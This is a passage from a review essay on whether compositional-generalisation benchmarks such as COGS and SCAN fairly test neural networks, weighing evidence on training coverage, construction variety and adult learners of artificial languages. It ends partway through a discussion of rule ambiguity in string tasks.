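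The other two changes test the second step. When no name occurred as a subject in training, accuracy on "Paula" as a subject fell from 92% to 22%, even though Jabbar and colleagues doubled the number of passes through the data to make up for the smaller training set. They see this as the same failure as with subject modifiers, because in both cases training leaves out a whole position. As a check, they removed names from object position instead, and accuracy on "Paula" as a subject was still 85%. So removing just any group of sentences with names does not have the same effect.

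The results for objects fit the account less well. Removing names from subject position cut the score for "Paula" as an object from 81% to 40%, even though the training data still contained many names as objects. Removing names from object position cut that score only to 62%. Jabbar and colleagues say they can't explain why subjects matter more.

The 62% is hard to reconcile with the view as a whole, because the network usually succeeded in a position where it had never seen a name. This may be because names and common nouns have the same form of entry in ReCOGS, and common nouns still occurred as objects. The network may have treated names as a kind of noun. If so, a network can infer where one class of phrase can occur from where a larger class containing it occurs, and it is fair to ask why it couldn't infer from noun phrases without a modifier that those with one can be subjects.

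Jabbar and colleagues report one figure per condition, without the number of runs or a measure of spread. Wu and colleagues suspected that scores on names with a single training example depend on when that example appears in training. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, though a fall from 92% to 3% almost certainly isn't.

### What a network learns from the sentences alone

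If the training sentences are evidence that modifiers belong in objects, a network should learn this without seeing any logical forms. Jabbar and colleagues took TinyBERT, a very small Transformer with 4.4 million parameters, reset its weights to random values, and trained it only on the English sentences in ReCOGS. They then gave it sentences with the preposition blanked out, such as "Emma ate the cake ___ the table" and "The cake ___ the table burned". The network could see the words on both sides of the gap.

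They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word, so less probable words have higher surprisal. For each sentence, they used the preposition to which the network gave the highest probability. Over 100 sentences of each kind, its average surprisal was 0.89 inside objects and 5.35 inside subjects. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 41% and 0.5%. The network had learned to predict a preposition after an object but hardly ever after a subject, even though ReCOGS includes some sentences with a modified object moved to the front.

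Jabbar and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is syntactic: the network has not learned to analyse sentences with modified subjects, whatever it has learned about meaning. They note that this conflicts with Yao and Koller, who examined the internal states of networks trained on COGS and argued that the part that encodes the sentence represents the new structure, but the part that generates the logical form fails to use it. The two studies measured different things in different networks, so both conclusions could be right for the networks studied. The surprisal result shows which of the two grammar rules this network came closer to learning, but not whether it should have learned that rule.

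### Putting the missing evidence back

Jabbar and colleagues next added training sentences in which a phrase with "beside" modifies the subject, such as "The cake beside the table burned". This gave the subject-modifier task the kind of evidence that the proper-name task already has. Phrases with "in" and "on" still occurred only inside objects, but a learner could now group the three prepositions together and infer from "beside" that phrases with "in" and "on" can also modify subjects. Accuracy on subject modifiers rose from 4% to 87%.

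For this to be a clean test, the designers would also have to remove "beside" from the test sentences, since the network has now practised on subjects of exactly that sort. Jabbar and colleagues describe a change to the training data only, and never mention a change to the test. But this can't account for most of the improvement unless "beside" dominates the test set. If a share *b* of the test sentences use "beside" and the network gets all of them right, its accuracy on the remaining sentences is

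(0.87 − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

With *b* at one third, that is still about 80%. The network must have applied much of what it learned from "beside" to "in" and "on", though a separate score for those two prepositions would have tested this directly.

Their last experiment used T5, a Transformer that Google had trained on a large amount of ordinary English text, which certainly includes sentences with modified subjects. After further training on ReCOGS, the 220-million-parameter version scored 76% on subject modifiers, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported an average of 4.5% for a small Transformer trained from scratch. T5 also scored 96% on names as subjects and 91% on names as objects. Jabbar and colleagues think that pretraining supplies evidence missing from the ReCOGS training data about where prepositional phrases can occur in English.

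T5 is also about fifty times larger than the small network, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of prior training. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Kim and Linzen found that making their Transformer nearly five times larger did not improve its average score on the new combinations in COGS.

Results on the original version of COGS pose a more serious difficulty. Every model in Wu and colleagues' survey scored 0% on its subject modifiers, including the pretrained models T5 and BART. Both had also been trained on plenty of English with modified subjects, so pretraining should have helped there too if the missing position were the only obstacle. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the position-based labels in COGS, since modifiers in the training data always go with fairly high numbers. Knowing where a phrase can occur in English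 is therefore not enough when the training data also leaves a gap in the output format, in this case modifiers with low numbers.

### What counts as a position

The claim that training must show where each kind of phrase can occur depends on how one divides a sentence into positions. SLOG, an extension of COGS with 17 structural tests, has one test that puts a prepositional phrase inside an indirect object, as in "Emma gave the cat on the mat a cookie", and another that puts one inside a subject. Neither placement occurs in training. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) compares the published scores of several systems with those of a new one.

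| System | In indirect objects | In subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| T5 (pretrained) | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA (pretrained) | 71.2% | 28.9% |
| AM-Parser (hand-written rules) | 90.4% | 57.6% |
| Wei's system (learned rules) | 100.0% | 0.0% |

If "position" means grammatical role, both tests are equally ill-posed, because the training data leaves out both roles. Yet the Transformer trained from scratch scores over 40% on one test and zero on the other.

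Wei offers an explanation based on the new system, which learns rules for combining neighbouring phrases. In the training data, every modifier is to the right of the verb. Modifiers in indirect objects are also on the right, so the system can handle them with rules it already has. A subject modifier is on the left, which requires an operation that training never shows. When sentences are divided this way, the training data covers the indirect object and lacks only the subject.

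Wei's explanation may not apply to Transformers, which have no such rules built in, but it does expose a gap in the view. A designer who wants to show every kind of phrase in every position must first decide whether "object" and "indirect object" are two positions or one, and the learner may divide positions differently.

### Advice to designers

Jabbar and colleagues don't want designers to give up structural tests. They admit they can't fully say when it is fair to keep a whole structure out of training, but they make three suggestions.

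They first ask designers to work out the routes to a solution beforehand and publish them with the benchmark. If no route exists, or if different routes lead to different answers, the task is not well-posed. For the proper-name task, a designer would write down the two steps above and point to the training examples that support each one. For subject modifiers, the designer would be unable to complete the second step, and so would know before training any model that something was missing.

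This seems useful and takes little effort, but it is incomplete as a definition. Some rule that gives a different answer, such as the rule that people only say "Paula" on its own, will almost always fit the training data too, so designers would also have to state the bias they assume.

Their second suggestion is to accept this and let researchers build a structural bias into a model when the data don't settle the question. For subject modifiers, it might be enough to build in the fact that subjects and objects are both noun phrases, so that the model doesn't learn a separate category for each. This amounts to choosing the first of the two grammar rules for the model. They cite the AM-Parser as a system with such a bias. Its 57.6% on subject modifiers in SLOG suggests that the bias helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

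Finally, Jabbar and colleagues recommend pretrained models, ideally ones that have learned from a realistic sample of the language. They accept that pretraining can expose a model to combinations that the designer meant to hold out, but they think the test remains valid as long as the model hasn't also learned to turn sentences into logical forms. T5 meets this condition for COGS, since its makers described it a year before COGS appeared. Jabbar and colleagues still see a use for small networks trained from scratch, because only these let a researcher change one part of the evidence and see the effect. Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky argue from an experiment with adults that tests like this one are fair to models. Jabbar and colleagues object that adults, like pretrained models, come to the test with a great deal of prior learning.

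### Harder, or ill-posed?

Moisio and colleagues object that none of these experiments shows the subject-modifier task to be ill-posed. Giving "Paula" a strange logical form just makes an easy task hard. Adding subjects with "beside" to the training data changes the subject-modifier task into an easier one, in which the structure is familiar and the model only has to treat "on" like "beside". The same objection applies to T5, whose pretraining text already contained modified subjects in ordinary English. In their view, the results show that this structural test is harder than this lexical one, and a difficult test can still be fair.

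This is right as a criticism of the experiments. Scores show which evidence a network uses, but a network can fail to use sufficient evidence, as the early score of zero on proper names shows.

Jabbar and colleagues can reply that their case doesn't depend on the scores, because anyone can check, without training a network, that the narrow grammar rule and the general one both fit the COGS training set. The experiments help to explain what networks do when both rules fit. Wu and colleagues' study of errors supports the same view. The correct logical form for "The cake on the table burned" says that the cake is on the table before it says what burned. That order never occurs in training, and their network never produced it on this test. The test therefore marked the network wrong for following a regularity in its training data.

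Moisio and colleagues also report a result that seems to refute the claim directly. They raised a Transformer's accuracy on subject modifiers from 1.7% to 92.4% by making the training data more varied, without putting a prepositional phrase inside any subject. Jabbar and colleagues could answer that the added sentences give the learner a reason to think that whatever can be an object can also be a subject, because they contain other complex noun phrases, such as "a dog eating a bone", in both positions. The original training data gave much less reason to think so, which is what Jabbar and colleagues had complained about.

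That reply gives up the claim that training must show each kind of phrase in each position, and keeps only the weaker claim that training must somehow make the general rule the better choice. The original COGS data already do this to a small extent, since names and simple phrases like "the cake" occur as both subjects and objects. The remaining disagreement is about how many other kinds of noun phrase a learner must see in both positions before we can reasonably expect it to handle a new kind in both.

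## The view that variety of examples can replace full coverage

Moisio and colleagues think a learner must see many different members of a category, but need not see each one in every position. Someone who knows dozens of verbs that combine freely with "twice" can reasonably say "jump twice" after hearing "jump" once, while someone who knows only three such verbs has much less evidence that this combination works. They extend this idea from words to whole constructions, and argue that structural tests have seemed so hard mainly because the training data contained very few constructions of the relevant kind.

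### More partners for each part

Some early evidence comes from SQOOP, a dataset of questions about pictures that Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues introduced in *Systematic Generalization* (2018). Each picture contains five scattered letters or digits, and each question names two characters and asks whether the first is left of, right of, above or below the second. The 36 possible characters form 36 × 35 = 1,260 ordered pairs. In the training questions, each first character appeared with only *k* different second characters, and the test used all the other pairs. Every training set had a million examples, so a larger *k* meant more pairs but no more data.

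The table gives error rates for two networks. MAC is a general-purpose design for answering questions about pictures. The module network is a tree of three small networks, called modules. Two modules are meant to find one character each and the third to judge the relation between them, but the network must learn which word to send to which module. Guessing would be wrong about half the time.

| Partners per character | Share of pairs in training | MAC | Module network |
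|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 18 | 51.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

When each character has only one partner, the first character in a question always predicts the second, so a network can treat the pair as a unit. With two partners, the module network scored almost perfectly in nine runs out of ten. When the researchers assigned the words to the modules by hand, modules arranged in a tree needed only one partner per character, while the same modules arranged in a chain failed even with 18. The variety needed therefore depends heavily on the learner.

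Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, used computer-drawn scenes of blocks that vary in size, material, shape and colour. For each of 29 pairs of values, such as "rubber cylinder", they removed the pair from the training pictures and questions, then compared accuracy on that pair with accuracy on familiar pairs. They measured variety by the number of possible combinations of the two attributes. Two materials and three shapes give 6, while eight colours and three shapes give 24.

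More training data did not close the gap. For LXMERT, a Transformer that processes pictures and text, the average gap settled at 5 to 6 percentage points as the training set grew to 560,000 examples. The gap varied widely between pairs of attributes. It settled at 7 to 14 points for pairs with 6 possible combinations, and was usually close to zero for pairs with 16 or more. Every pair with 16 or more combinations involved colour, which could have explained the smaller gap, so the researchers also varied the number of colour and shape combinations in training from 4 to 24. The gap was again larger with fewer combinations.

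In both studies, though, more variety also meant more coverage. A character with 18 partners has been seen with about half of all possible partners, and a training set with 4 combinations of colour and shape contains only a sixth of the 24. The results would look much the same if the share of combinations in training mattered rather than their variety.

### More verbs in SCAN

Adding verbs to SCAN separates the two explanations, because "jump" remains just as isolated however many other verbs there are. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs like "swim" and "clap", which follow the same rules as "walk", without enlarging the training set or changing the test. With enough extra verbs, both a Transformer and a recurrent network became nearly perfect on "jump". When the researchers isolated ten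 verbs at once and kept 100 others in full use, their best Transformer still got 94.5% of more than 77,000 test commands right.

In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) report that their Transformer scored 3.5% on "jump" with the usual training data, 77.4% with twice as many basic words like "walk", and 99.7% with twenty times as many. Their training sets grew along with the vocabulary, so they used a related test, with "around right", to check the effect of training-set size. Doubling the vocabulary gave 73.0% on this test. The twentyfold vocabulary gave 96.1% with a training set of the same size as the doubled one and 99.4% with the full-sized set, so most of the gain from the larger vocabulary came without extra data.

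The effect was much weaker on GeoQuery, a set of questions written by people, where the best result on one split was 47.9%, up from 42.4%. Zhou and colleagues point out that GeoQuery poses difficulties besides new words.

Extra verbs help only if each appears often enough in training. Patel and colleagues tried a skewed training set in which 60% of the verbs occurred in just one longer command each, and the networks did poorly. Wilson and Frank (2023) tested a more extreme case in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They taught networks 100 symbols, each with its own output, and an operator that repeats an output three times. Up to 36 of the symbols also appeared with the operator in training, and the test applied it to others. Out of 1,200 networks of four designs, only one tripled every test symbol. Although 36 examples is a lot for such a simple rule, each symbol occurred in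 at most two very short examples, so the training data gave little evidence that the symbols belonged to one category.

Two explanations for why variety works have different consequences for fairness. Patel and colleagues found that the network's internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of other verbs as the number of verbs grew, which suggests that variety helps the network recognise a category. Zhou and colleagues suggest that variety makes memorisation harder. A network can memorise the commands for three verbs one by one, but with hundreds of verbs it is easier to learn the rule. If that is the main reason, the original data may already have contained enough evidence for the rule, and the extra verbs only made the network less likely to memorise.

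An experiment by Patel and colleagues offers some support for this. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It did very poorly on "jump" when the second round of training could change the whole network, but was nearly perfect when they froze everything except the layers that represent individual words. The original data were enough for a network that had already learned to treat verbs alike, so in this case variety was a source of inductive bias.

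### Counting constructions

Moisio and colleagues' contribution is a definition that treats words and phrases in the same way. They use Grammatical Framework, a system for writing grammars in which every rule is a function that builds a phrase of some type. They call such a function a constructor:

*f*: *T*₁ × … × *T*ₙ → *T*

The type diversity of *T* is the number of different constructors that build phrases of type *T*. "A cat" and "the mice" add only one to this number, because the same constructor builds both from a determiner and a noun. "A cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic" come from another constructor, which adds a prepositional phrase. Replacing "cat" with "dog" adds to the diversity of nouns, since a word is a constructor that takes no input, but not to the diversity of noun phrases.

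By this count, the original COGS training set has three kinds of noun phrase: names, simple phrases like "a cat", and phrases with a prepositional phrase, which occur only as objects. The word types in the lexical tests range from 20 members, for verbs like "say", to about 400, for nouns. Moisio and colleagues think this difference explains why networks did so much better on the lexical tests than on the structural ones.

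### Labels or variety?

Their argument starts from an experiment by Wu and colleagues, whose rival explanation was that the position-based labels in COGS caused the failures on subject modifiers. Wu and colleagues tried three changes that move modifiers to new positions without putting a prepositional phrase inside a subject.

- They moved some modified objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". A Transformer's accuracy on subject modifiers rose from 0% to 18.6%.
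- They also scattered the filler word "um" through some sentences, which shifts the numbers of all later words. Accuracy rose slightly further, to 20.5%.
- In a separate version, they added participial phrases to subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". This gave 24.7%.

The logical forms mark participial phrases with the symbol `acl` and prepositional phrases with `nmod`. When Wu and colleagues used `nmod` for both, accuracy jumped to 82.7%. In that version, "painting" works just like a preposition, so the network has in effect already seen prepositional phrases in subjects.

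Moisio and colleagues tested the explanation based on labels by training Transformers with and without participial phrases in objects. The subject-modifier task needs modifiers with low numbers, and participial phrases in subjects provide those. If labels were the obstacle, participial phrases in objects should therefore be unnecessary.

| Participial phrases in training | Symbol | Accuracy on subject modifiers |
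|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| In subjects and objects | `acl` | 32.0% |
| In subjects only | `acl` | 0.2% |
| In subjects and objects | `nmod` | 83.8% |
| In subjects only | `nmod` | 81.8% |

With the separate symbol, almost all of the gain depended on participial phrases in objects, even though the test concerns subjects. Moisio and colleagues conclude that training on a new kind of noun phrase in both subject and object positions helps the network, because it suggests that noun phrases are interchangeable.

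This shows that new labels are not enough, but the version with participial phrases only in subjects also introduces a misleading pattern. One kind of modifier occurs only in subjects and the other only in objects, which gives a learner good evidence that each position has its own kind. Labels still have an effect, since moving objects to the front brought accuracy to 18.6% without adding a new kind of modifier.

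### From 1.7% to 92.4%

Moisio and colleagues then added constructions to COGS one after another, but kept prepositional phrases out of subjects. They also simplified the logical forms and accepted their parts in any order. These two changes alone raised accuracy from 0% to 2.1%. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it and gives the mean and standard deviation over 12 runs.

| Addition to training | Example | Accuracy |
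|---|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | "a cat on a mat" | 1.7% ± 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% ± 4.3 |
| Participial phrases in objects | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% ± 8.5 |
| Adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% ± 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | "a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% ± 18.2 |
| Plural nouns | "big dogs" | 69.3% ± 12.7 |
| Verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% ± 10.2 |
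| Two artificial constructions | "big dogs a1 a bone" | 92.4% ± 1.9 |

The first row controls for size. The additions made the dataset up to 60% larger, so the researchers enlarged the original by the same amount, using new sentences with familiar constructions. This made no real difference. Adding tenses is a second control, since it adds variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. It raised the mean by 4 points, less than one standard error of the difference. Adding relative clauses raised it by over four standard errors, and adding adjectives or plurals raised it by about two each.

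*Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows* (Henry, 2026) seems at first to contradict the size control. Henry trained a small pretrained Transformer on parts of COGS and found that the number of distinct training sentences mattered most. Training sets that covered more pairs of elements scored 26.2 points higher on the easier test items, but they also contained about 4,000 distinct sentences instead of 200. By Henry's estimate, the extra sentences raised the score by 30.2 points, the unusual choice of sentences lowered it by 4.3, and the coverage of pairs raised it by only 0.4.

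The two findings are compatible. Going from 200 sentences to 4,000 adds many new words and constructions, whereas Moisio and colleagues added more examples of the same kind to the full COGS training set. Henry's result is weak evidence against the importance of coverage, because the training sets in the matched comparison differed by only 15 percentage points in the share of pairs they covered.

### Words and structures compared directly

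In COGS, lexical and structural tests differ in many ways besides type diversity. To compare them more directly, Moisio and colleagues built 120 versions of SCAN of roughly equal size, with different numbers of constructors at three levels. At each level, they held out one constructor except for a single simple training example.

1. The lowest level consists of verbs, and the held-out verb is "jump".
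2. The middle level consists of patterns that combine a verb with a direction, and the held-out pattern is "opposite". Training shows only that "walk opposite right" gives `RTURN RTURN WALK`. The added patterns have invented names. For example, "walk avaa left" gives `LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN`.
3. The highest level consists of patterns that reorder or repeat three verb phrases. In the held-out pattern, the second phrase comes first, then the third, then the first, so the inputs "walk", "look" and "run" give `LOOK AND RUN AND WALK`.

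Accuracy was about 0% to 3% at all three levels with few constructors, and reached 60% to 90% with many. The structural cases were not noticeably harder than the lexical one. Accuracy also rose with compound divergence, a measure of how differently training and test data combine their parts, although *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) had linked higher divergence to lower accuracy.

Variety at one level could help or harm generalisation at another. Adding 90 new direction patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when the training data included 10 added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90 added verbs. The training set stayed nearly the same size, so more patterns meant fewer examples of each.

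This is the best evidence that words and structures are not different in kind for a Transformer. Someone who shares Jabbar and colleagues' view could object that a single word marks each new structure, so a network could treat "opposite" as one more word of the same class as "around" and "avaa". That is partly right, but the network must also work out from a single example what pattern "opposite" stands for and apply it to other verbs in longer commands. It's hard to see what more a structural test in SCAN could require.

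### Is the missing evidence still missing?

Among the additions in the COGS series, adjectives and plurals look nothing like prepositional phrases, so they can help only in a general way, by showing that many kinds of noun phrase occur as both subject and object. Relative clauses and participial phrases are closer because, like prepositional phrases, they put extra material between the subject noun and its verb.

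The artificial constructions are closer still. "The dog a2 a deck" has the same shape as "the dog on a deck", and its logical form also has two nouns and a relation between them. Moisio and colleagues stress that the relation has a different name from `nmod`, so the network can't just reuse a symbol. But a network could still do well on the test by treating "on" like "a2", much as one could treat "on" like "beside" after Jabbar and colleagues added "beside" to subjects. The 73.3% reached with natural constructions is therefore better evidence for the variety view than the 92.4%.

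Variety also doesn't solve a statistical problem. Suppose *n* kinds of noun phrase have all occurred in both positions. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives odds of (*n* + 1):1 that the next kind will too. Going from two kinds to five raises these odds from 3:1 to 6:1. But these odds are for a kind the learner has barely met, and prepositional phrases occur in training again and again, always in objects. Under the general rule, a run of 100 object modifiers has a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Even with a hundred other kinds of noun phrase, the odds would be roughly 2,000:1 against the general rule.

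More variety may even make the gap more conspicuous. If every other kind of noun phrase occurs on both sides of the verb, a kind that occurs on only one side looks like an exception, as "asleep" does among adjectives. The networks' scores rose anyway, so their inductive bias evidently doesn't lead them to treat such a gap as an exception.

This problem hardly arises for "jump", "Paula" or the held-out patterns in the 120 SCAN versions. Each occurs only once, so evidence from the rest of the category can settle the matter. Variety is a much better argument for the fairness of tests like these than for the fairness of the subject-modifier task. To make that task fairer, a designer could also use fewer object modifiers in training.

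### How much variety is enough?

Moisio and colleagues' results on SLOG show that the number of constructors can't be the whole explanation. They changed the output format and added adjectives, participial phrases, plurals and tenses, and average accuracy over the tests they used rose from 27.7% to 47.7%. They attribute most of this gain to the variety of noun phrases, but it was very uneven. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 35% on prepositional phrases in subjects, and from nearly zero to around 80% on one test of nested clauses. On relative clauses in subjects, it rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%, even though all three tests put a noun phrase in a new role and the same additions were available for each.

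The count also depends on the grammar. In Grammatical Framework, "on a mat" attaches to the noun "cat" before the determiner does, so it adds to the diversity of nouns. In some other grammars it attaches to the whole phrase "a cat". Plurals belong to another type, number. Moisio and colleagues count all of these as noun-phrase diversity because, in their data, they never occur outside noun phrases. This choice is reasonable, but a researcher who decided what to count after seeing the scores could make almost any result fit. The tenses are therefore valuable evidence, because the hypothesis predicted that they would not help and they barely did.

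Networks trained on the same data from different random starting states also scored very differently. With relative clauses added, the standard deviation was 18 points around a mean of 55%. Accuracy usually levelled off before 100%, and Moisio and colleagues say their results do not show that enough variety would bring Transformers to perfect or human-level generalisation.

All of these networks were small by current standards, and those in the SCAN experiments had only about a million parameters. It is hard to predict how larger ones would perform. Patel and colleagues found that larger networks did worse on "jump" when there were few verbs, probably because they could memorise more, and that adding verbs reduced this effect. Large language models are trained on far more constructions than any of these training sets contain, which also makes it difficult to exclude a construction from their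 training data.

There is also no agreed threshold, so a designer can't look up how many verbs or noun phrases make a test fair. Zhou and colleagues reached 77% on "jump" by doubling the vocabulary, while Moisio and colleagues got 3% after adding ten verbs to the usual three, though they used a different network and a version of SCAN with different patterns. If the threshold is whatever a particular network needs, every failure can be put down to too little variety, and no test can count against a network. The view needs a standard that doesn't depend on the model being tested, and Moisio and colleagues appeal to what people can do.

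## The view that models may be asked to do what people can do

If people reach the intended generalisation from evidence like the training data, that evidence is enough for at least one kind of learner. It then seems fair to test any model that is supposed to handle language as people do. On this view, the designer doesn't have to show that only one rule fits the data, or that training contains enough constructions. But it is hard to find people whose evidence was comparable, since almost everyone who takes part in an experiment already speaks a language.

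### Hadley's levels of systematicity

After Fodor's 1988 challenge, several researchers built networks that could process sentences absent from their training data. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992), Hadley asked how new those sentences were. He distinguished three levels of systematicity and returned to them in a 1994 review.

1. A weakly systematic learner handles new sentences with familiar structures, after training in which every word appeared in every position it can occupy.
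2. A quasi-systematic learner also handles sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if it has already met "Tom" as the object of a simple sentence.
3. A strongly systematic learner handles words in positions where they never appeared in training.

One network Hadley examined, by St. John and McClelland, found the right meaning for 97% of 250 new sentences. The language had only 2,000 sentences, and each noun filled each position in 200 of them. Training could have lacked a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which is practically impossible if the researchers chose the test sentences at random. The network had therefore shown only weak systematicity.

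Hadley argued that people reach the strongest level. A child who has just learned the word "otter" from her mother's pointing may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", although she has never heard the word as a subject. The proper-name task and the "jump" test require roughly this ability. The subject-modifier task has no clear place on the scale, because the scale grades the positions of words and the task moves a whole kind of phrase. Hadley's evidence from children mostly concerns nouns, so it supports the lexical tests much better than the structural ones.

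Some researchers, including Hadley and Hayward (1995) in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, replied by building better networks. Others doubted the evidence about people. Phillips and Halford (1997), in *Systematicity*, mention the objection that an experimenter can hardly control what participants already know. They also cite evidence that most people can infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q" when the content is familiar, but do much worse when it is abstract.

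Phillips and Halford answered with an experiment. Participants saw a meaningless string and a shape, and had to predict which string came next. The four strings in each task behaved like the corners of a square, and the two shapes like a horizontal and a vertical move, but nobody told the participants this. Each new task had new strings and shapes but the same structure. By the fourth task, 12 participants made an average of two errors in their first eight predictions. Someone who had noticed only simple regularities, such as that no string leads to itself, would have averaged 3.34. People probably did carry the structure over from earlier tasks, though the difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

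A standard network learned one complete task and then seven of the eight combinations in a second task, but it never got the eighth right. Phillips and Halford explain that more settings of the network's weights fit seven combinations than fit all eight, so training on seven did not favour the settings that fit all eight.

### Long subjects and short phrases

Moisio and colleagues give an example that readers can try for themselves. It is a sentence with a 32-word subject, which begins "The fact that the hedgehog ate almost the whole cake", and it goes on to say that this fact impressed Noah. Hardly anyone will have seen that exact structure as a subject before, yet it is easy to follow.

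This shows that people understand new structures, but an English speaker has already met all the ingredients, including relative clauses and prepositional phrases, in other subjects. The subject-modifier task keeps one ingredient out of subjects. Children also face a less extreme gap. The speech to children that Kim and Linzen examined contained 13 modified subjects and many phrases like "a disk from a game" standing alone, so a child hears modified nouns outside objects. Kim and Linzen left open whether people would generalise without any such evidence.

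The demonstration does suggest that understanding a sentence is easier than knowing whether people would say it, a difference that the dispute over grammar rules tends to hide. English speakers know what "the asleep cat" means, although they would not use the phrase. In COGS, the model only has to interpret a sentence it is given. A learner could conclude that modifiers belong only in objects and still work out what "The cake on the table burned" must mean, because the narrow rule doesn't give the sentence a different meaning.

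### Teaching adults a verb-first language

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, ran the experiment that Kim and Linzen had called for. They invented an eight-word language with five names for shapes, a verb meaning roughly "hit", a verb meaning "hop", and one modifier. The verb comes first, then the subject, then the object, and the modifier follows its noun. If "dap" means "hit", "fim" is a circle, "vab" is a square and "zog" means "blue", then "dap fim vab-zog" means that the circle hits the blue square.

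The participants were adult native speakers of English. In each of 20 training examples, they watched a short video and guessed the sentence that described it. If they were wrong, they saw the right answer and had to type it before moving on. The names of the shapes stayed on the screen, but participants had to work out the other three words. The modifier appeared only on objects.

The participants then described 14 scenes without feedback. Five came from training, five needed new sentences with familiar structures, and four needed a modifier on the subject. Kim and Smolensky analysed only the participants who got all five familiar scenes right.

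In the first experiment, the modifier meant "blue". English colour words can modify subjects as well as objects, so participants could have been following English. In the second experiment, the modifier meant that a shape cracked as a result of the collision. In English, a resultative modifier like this can describe the object, as in "The man wiped the table clean". But "The man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted the man. Kim and Smolensky therefore expected that knowing English would make participants less likely to put the modifier on subjects.

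| | Colour | Cracking |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with complete data | 68 | 112 |
| Participants who learned the language | 26 | 55 |
| Correct on new sentences with familiar structures | 98% | 94% |
| Correct on sentences with modified subjects | 88% | 68% |

With colours, 22 of the 26 successful learners put the modifier on the subject in all four test scenes. With cracking, just under half of the 55 did so every time, 21 did so at least once but not every time, and 7 never did.

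Both scores for modified subjects are significantly above 50%, which Kim and Smolensky took as chance because they assumed participants were choosing between two rules. Their test treats each participant's four answers as independent, so the 68% is weaker evidence than it looks, especially as one of the two word lists gave an only just significant result. Comparing participants rather than individual answers avoids this problem, and far more participants consistently used the general rule than the narrow one.

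Kim and Smolensky conclude that the COGS test is fair "insofar as we are interested in human-like compositional generalization". They apply this both to models of human cognition and to AI systems that should interpret language as people do.

The conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The modifier was a single word joined to its noun by a hyphen, so a participant could have treated "vab-zog" almost as a name for a blue square. A prepositional phrase adds a second noun and separates the subject from its verb. Kim and Smolensky tried prepositional phrases in pilot studies, but only 10% of participants learned the language.

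### What adults bring with them

Jabbar and colleagues make two objections. The first is the one about prior learning, which they say also makes adults quick to pick up a pattern from a few examples. A network trained from scratch has neither the prior learning nor the quickness that comes with it.

This objection seems right, and the second experiment doesn't answer it. The unfamiliar word order and meaning stop participants from copying English constructions directly, but participants can still assume that subjects and objects are the same kind of phrase. The test depends on that assumption, which nobody could learn from 20 examples of an otherwise unknown language.

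But the objection applies only to networks trained from scratch. A model trained on a large amount of English has also had the chance to learn that subjects and objects are alike, and Jabbar and colleagues themselves recommend pretrained models. For these models, the two sides almost agree that the test is fair, though for different reasons.

Their second objection is that nobody knows what the participants in the cracking experiment meant. A sentence with the modifier on the subject might have meant "The broken circle hit the triangle" or "The circle that broke hit the triangle", both ordinary English. If so, knowing English gave participants no reason to avoid that answer.

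Kim and Smolensky asked participants what the new words meant. Many wrote "broken" or "break", and one wrote "some adjective meaning broke". Kim and Smolensky warn that a near-equivalent in English doesn't show what structure a participant had in mind. They are right, but this leaves them without evidence that participants had a resultative in mind, so the second objection largely succeeds. The first experiment already let participants draw on English, and the second may have too.

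Jabbar and colleagues don't claim to know what people would do without that help. They say it is too early to say whether models generalise like humans, because it is so hard to limit human participants to the knowledge an untrained network has.

### Tests that leave the answer open on purpose

Kim and Smolensky also give a defence of the test that doesn't depend on their results. They accept that both grammar rules fit the training data, and say that such a test is meant to work this way. If the data ruled out one of the rules, every good learner would give the same answer and the test would provide no evidence about inductive bias.

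In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen used English questions in this way, training networks to turn statements such as "The walrus can sing" into questions such as "Can the walrus sing?" A learner could conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. For "The walrus that can giggle will sing", the first rule produces "Can the walrus that giggle will sing?" and the second produces "Will the walrus that can giggle sing?" Among the networks they compared, only those with a built-in tree structure consistently favoured rules based on sentence structure.

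In 2021, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni studied a minimal version of the idea, using strings built from two letters. Wilson and Frank report that the pair trained networks on four nine-letter strings. The correct answer was always the middle letter, which was also the fifth, so the networks could have learned either rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni then tested them on shorter and longer strings, where the two rules give different answers. They concluded that Transformers prefer the middle-letter rule, which they took as a sign of hierarchical structure.

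Wilson and Frank noticed a third rule that fits the training data, which is to give whichever letter is rarer.

| String | Middle letter | Fifth letter | Rarer letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa (original test) | b | a | b |
| abaaa (added test) | a | a | b |

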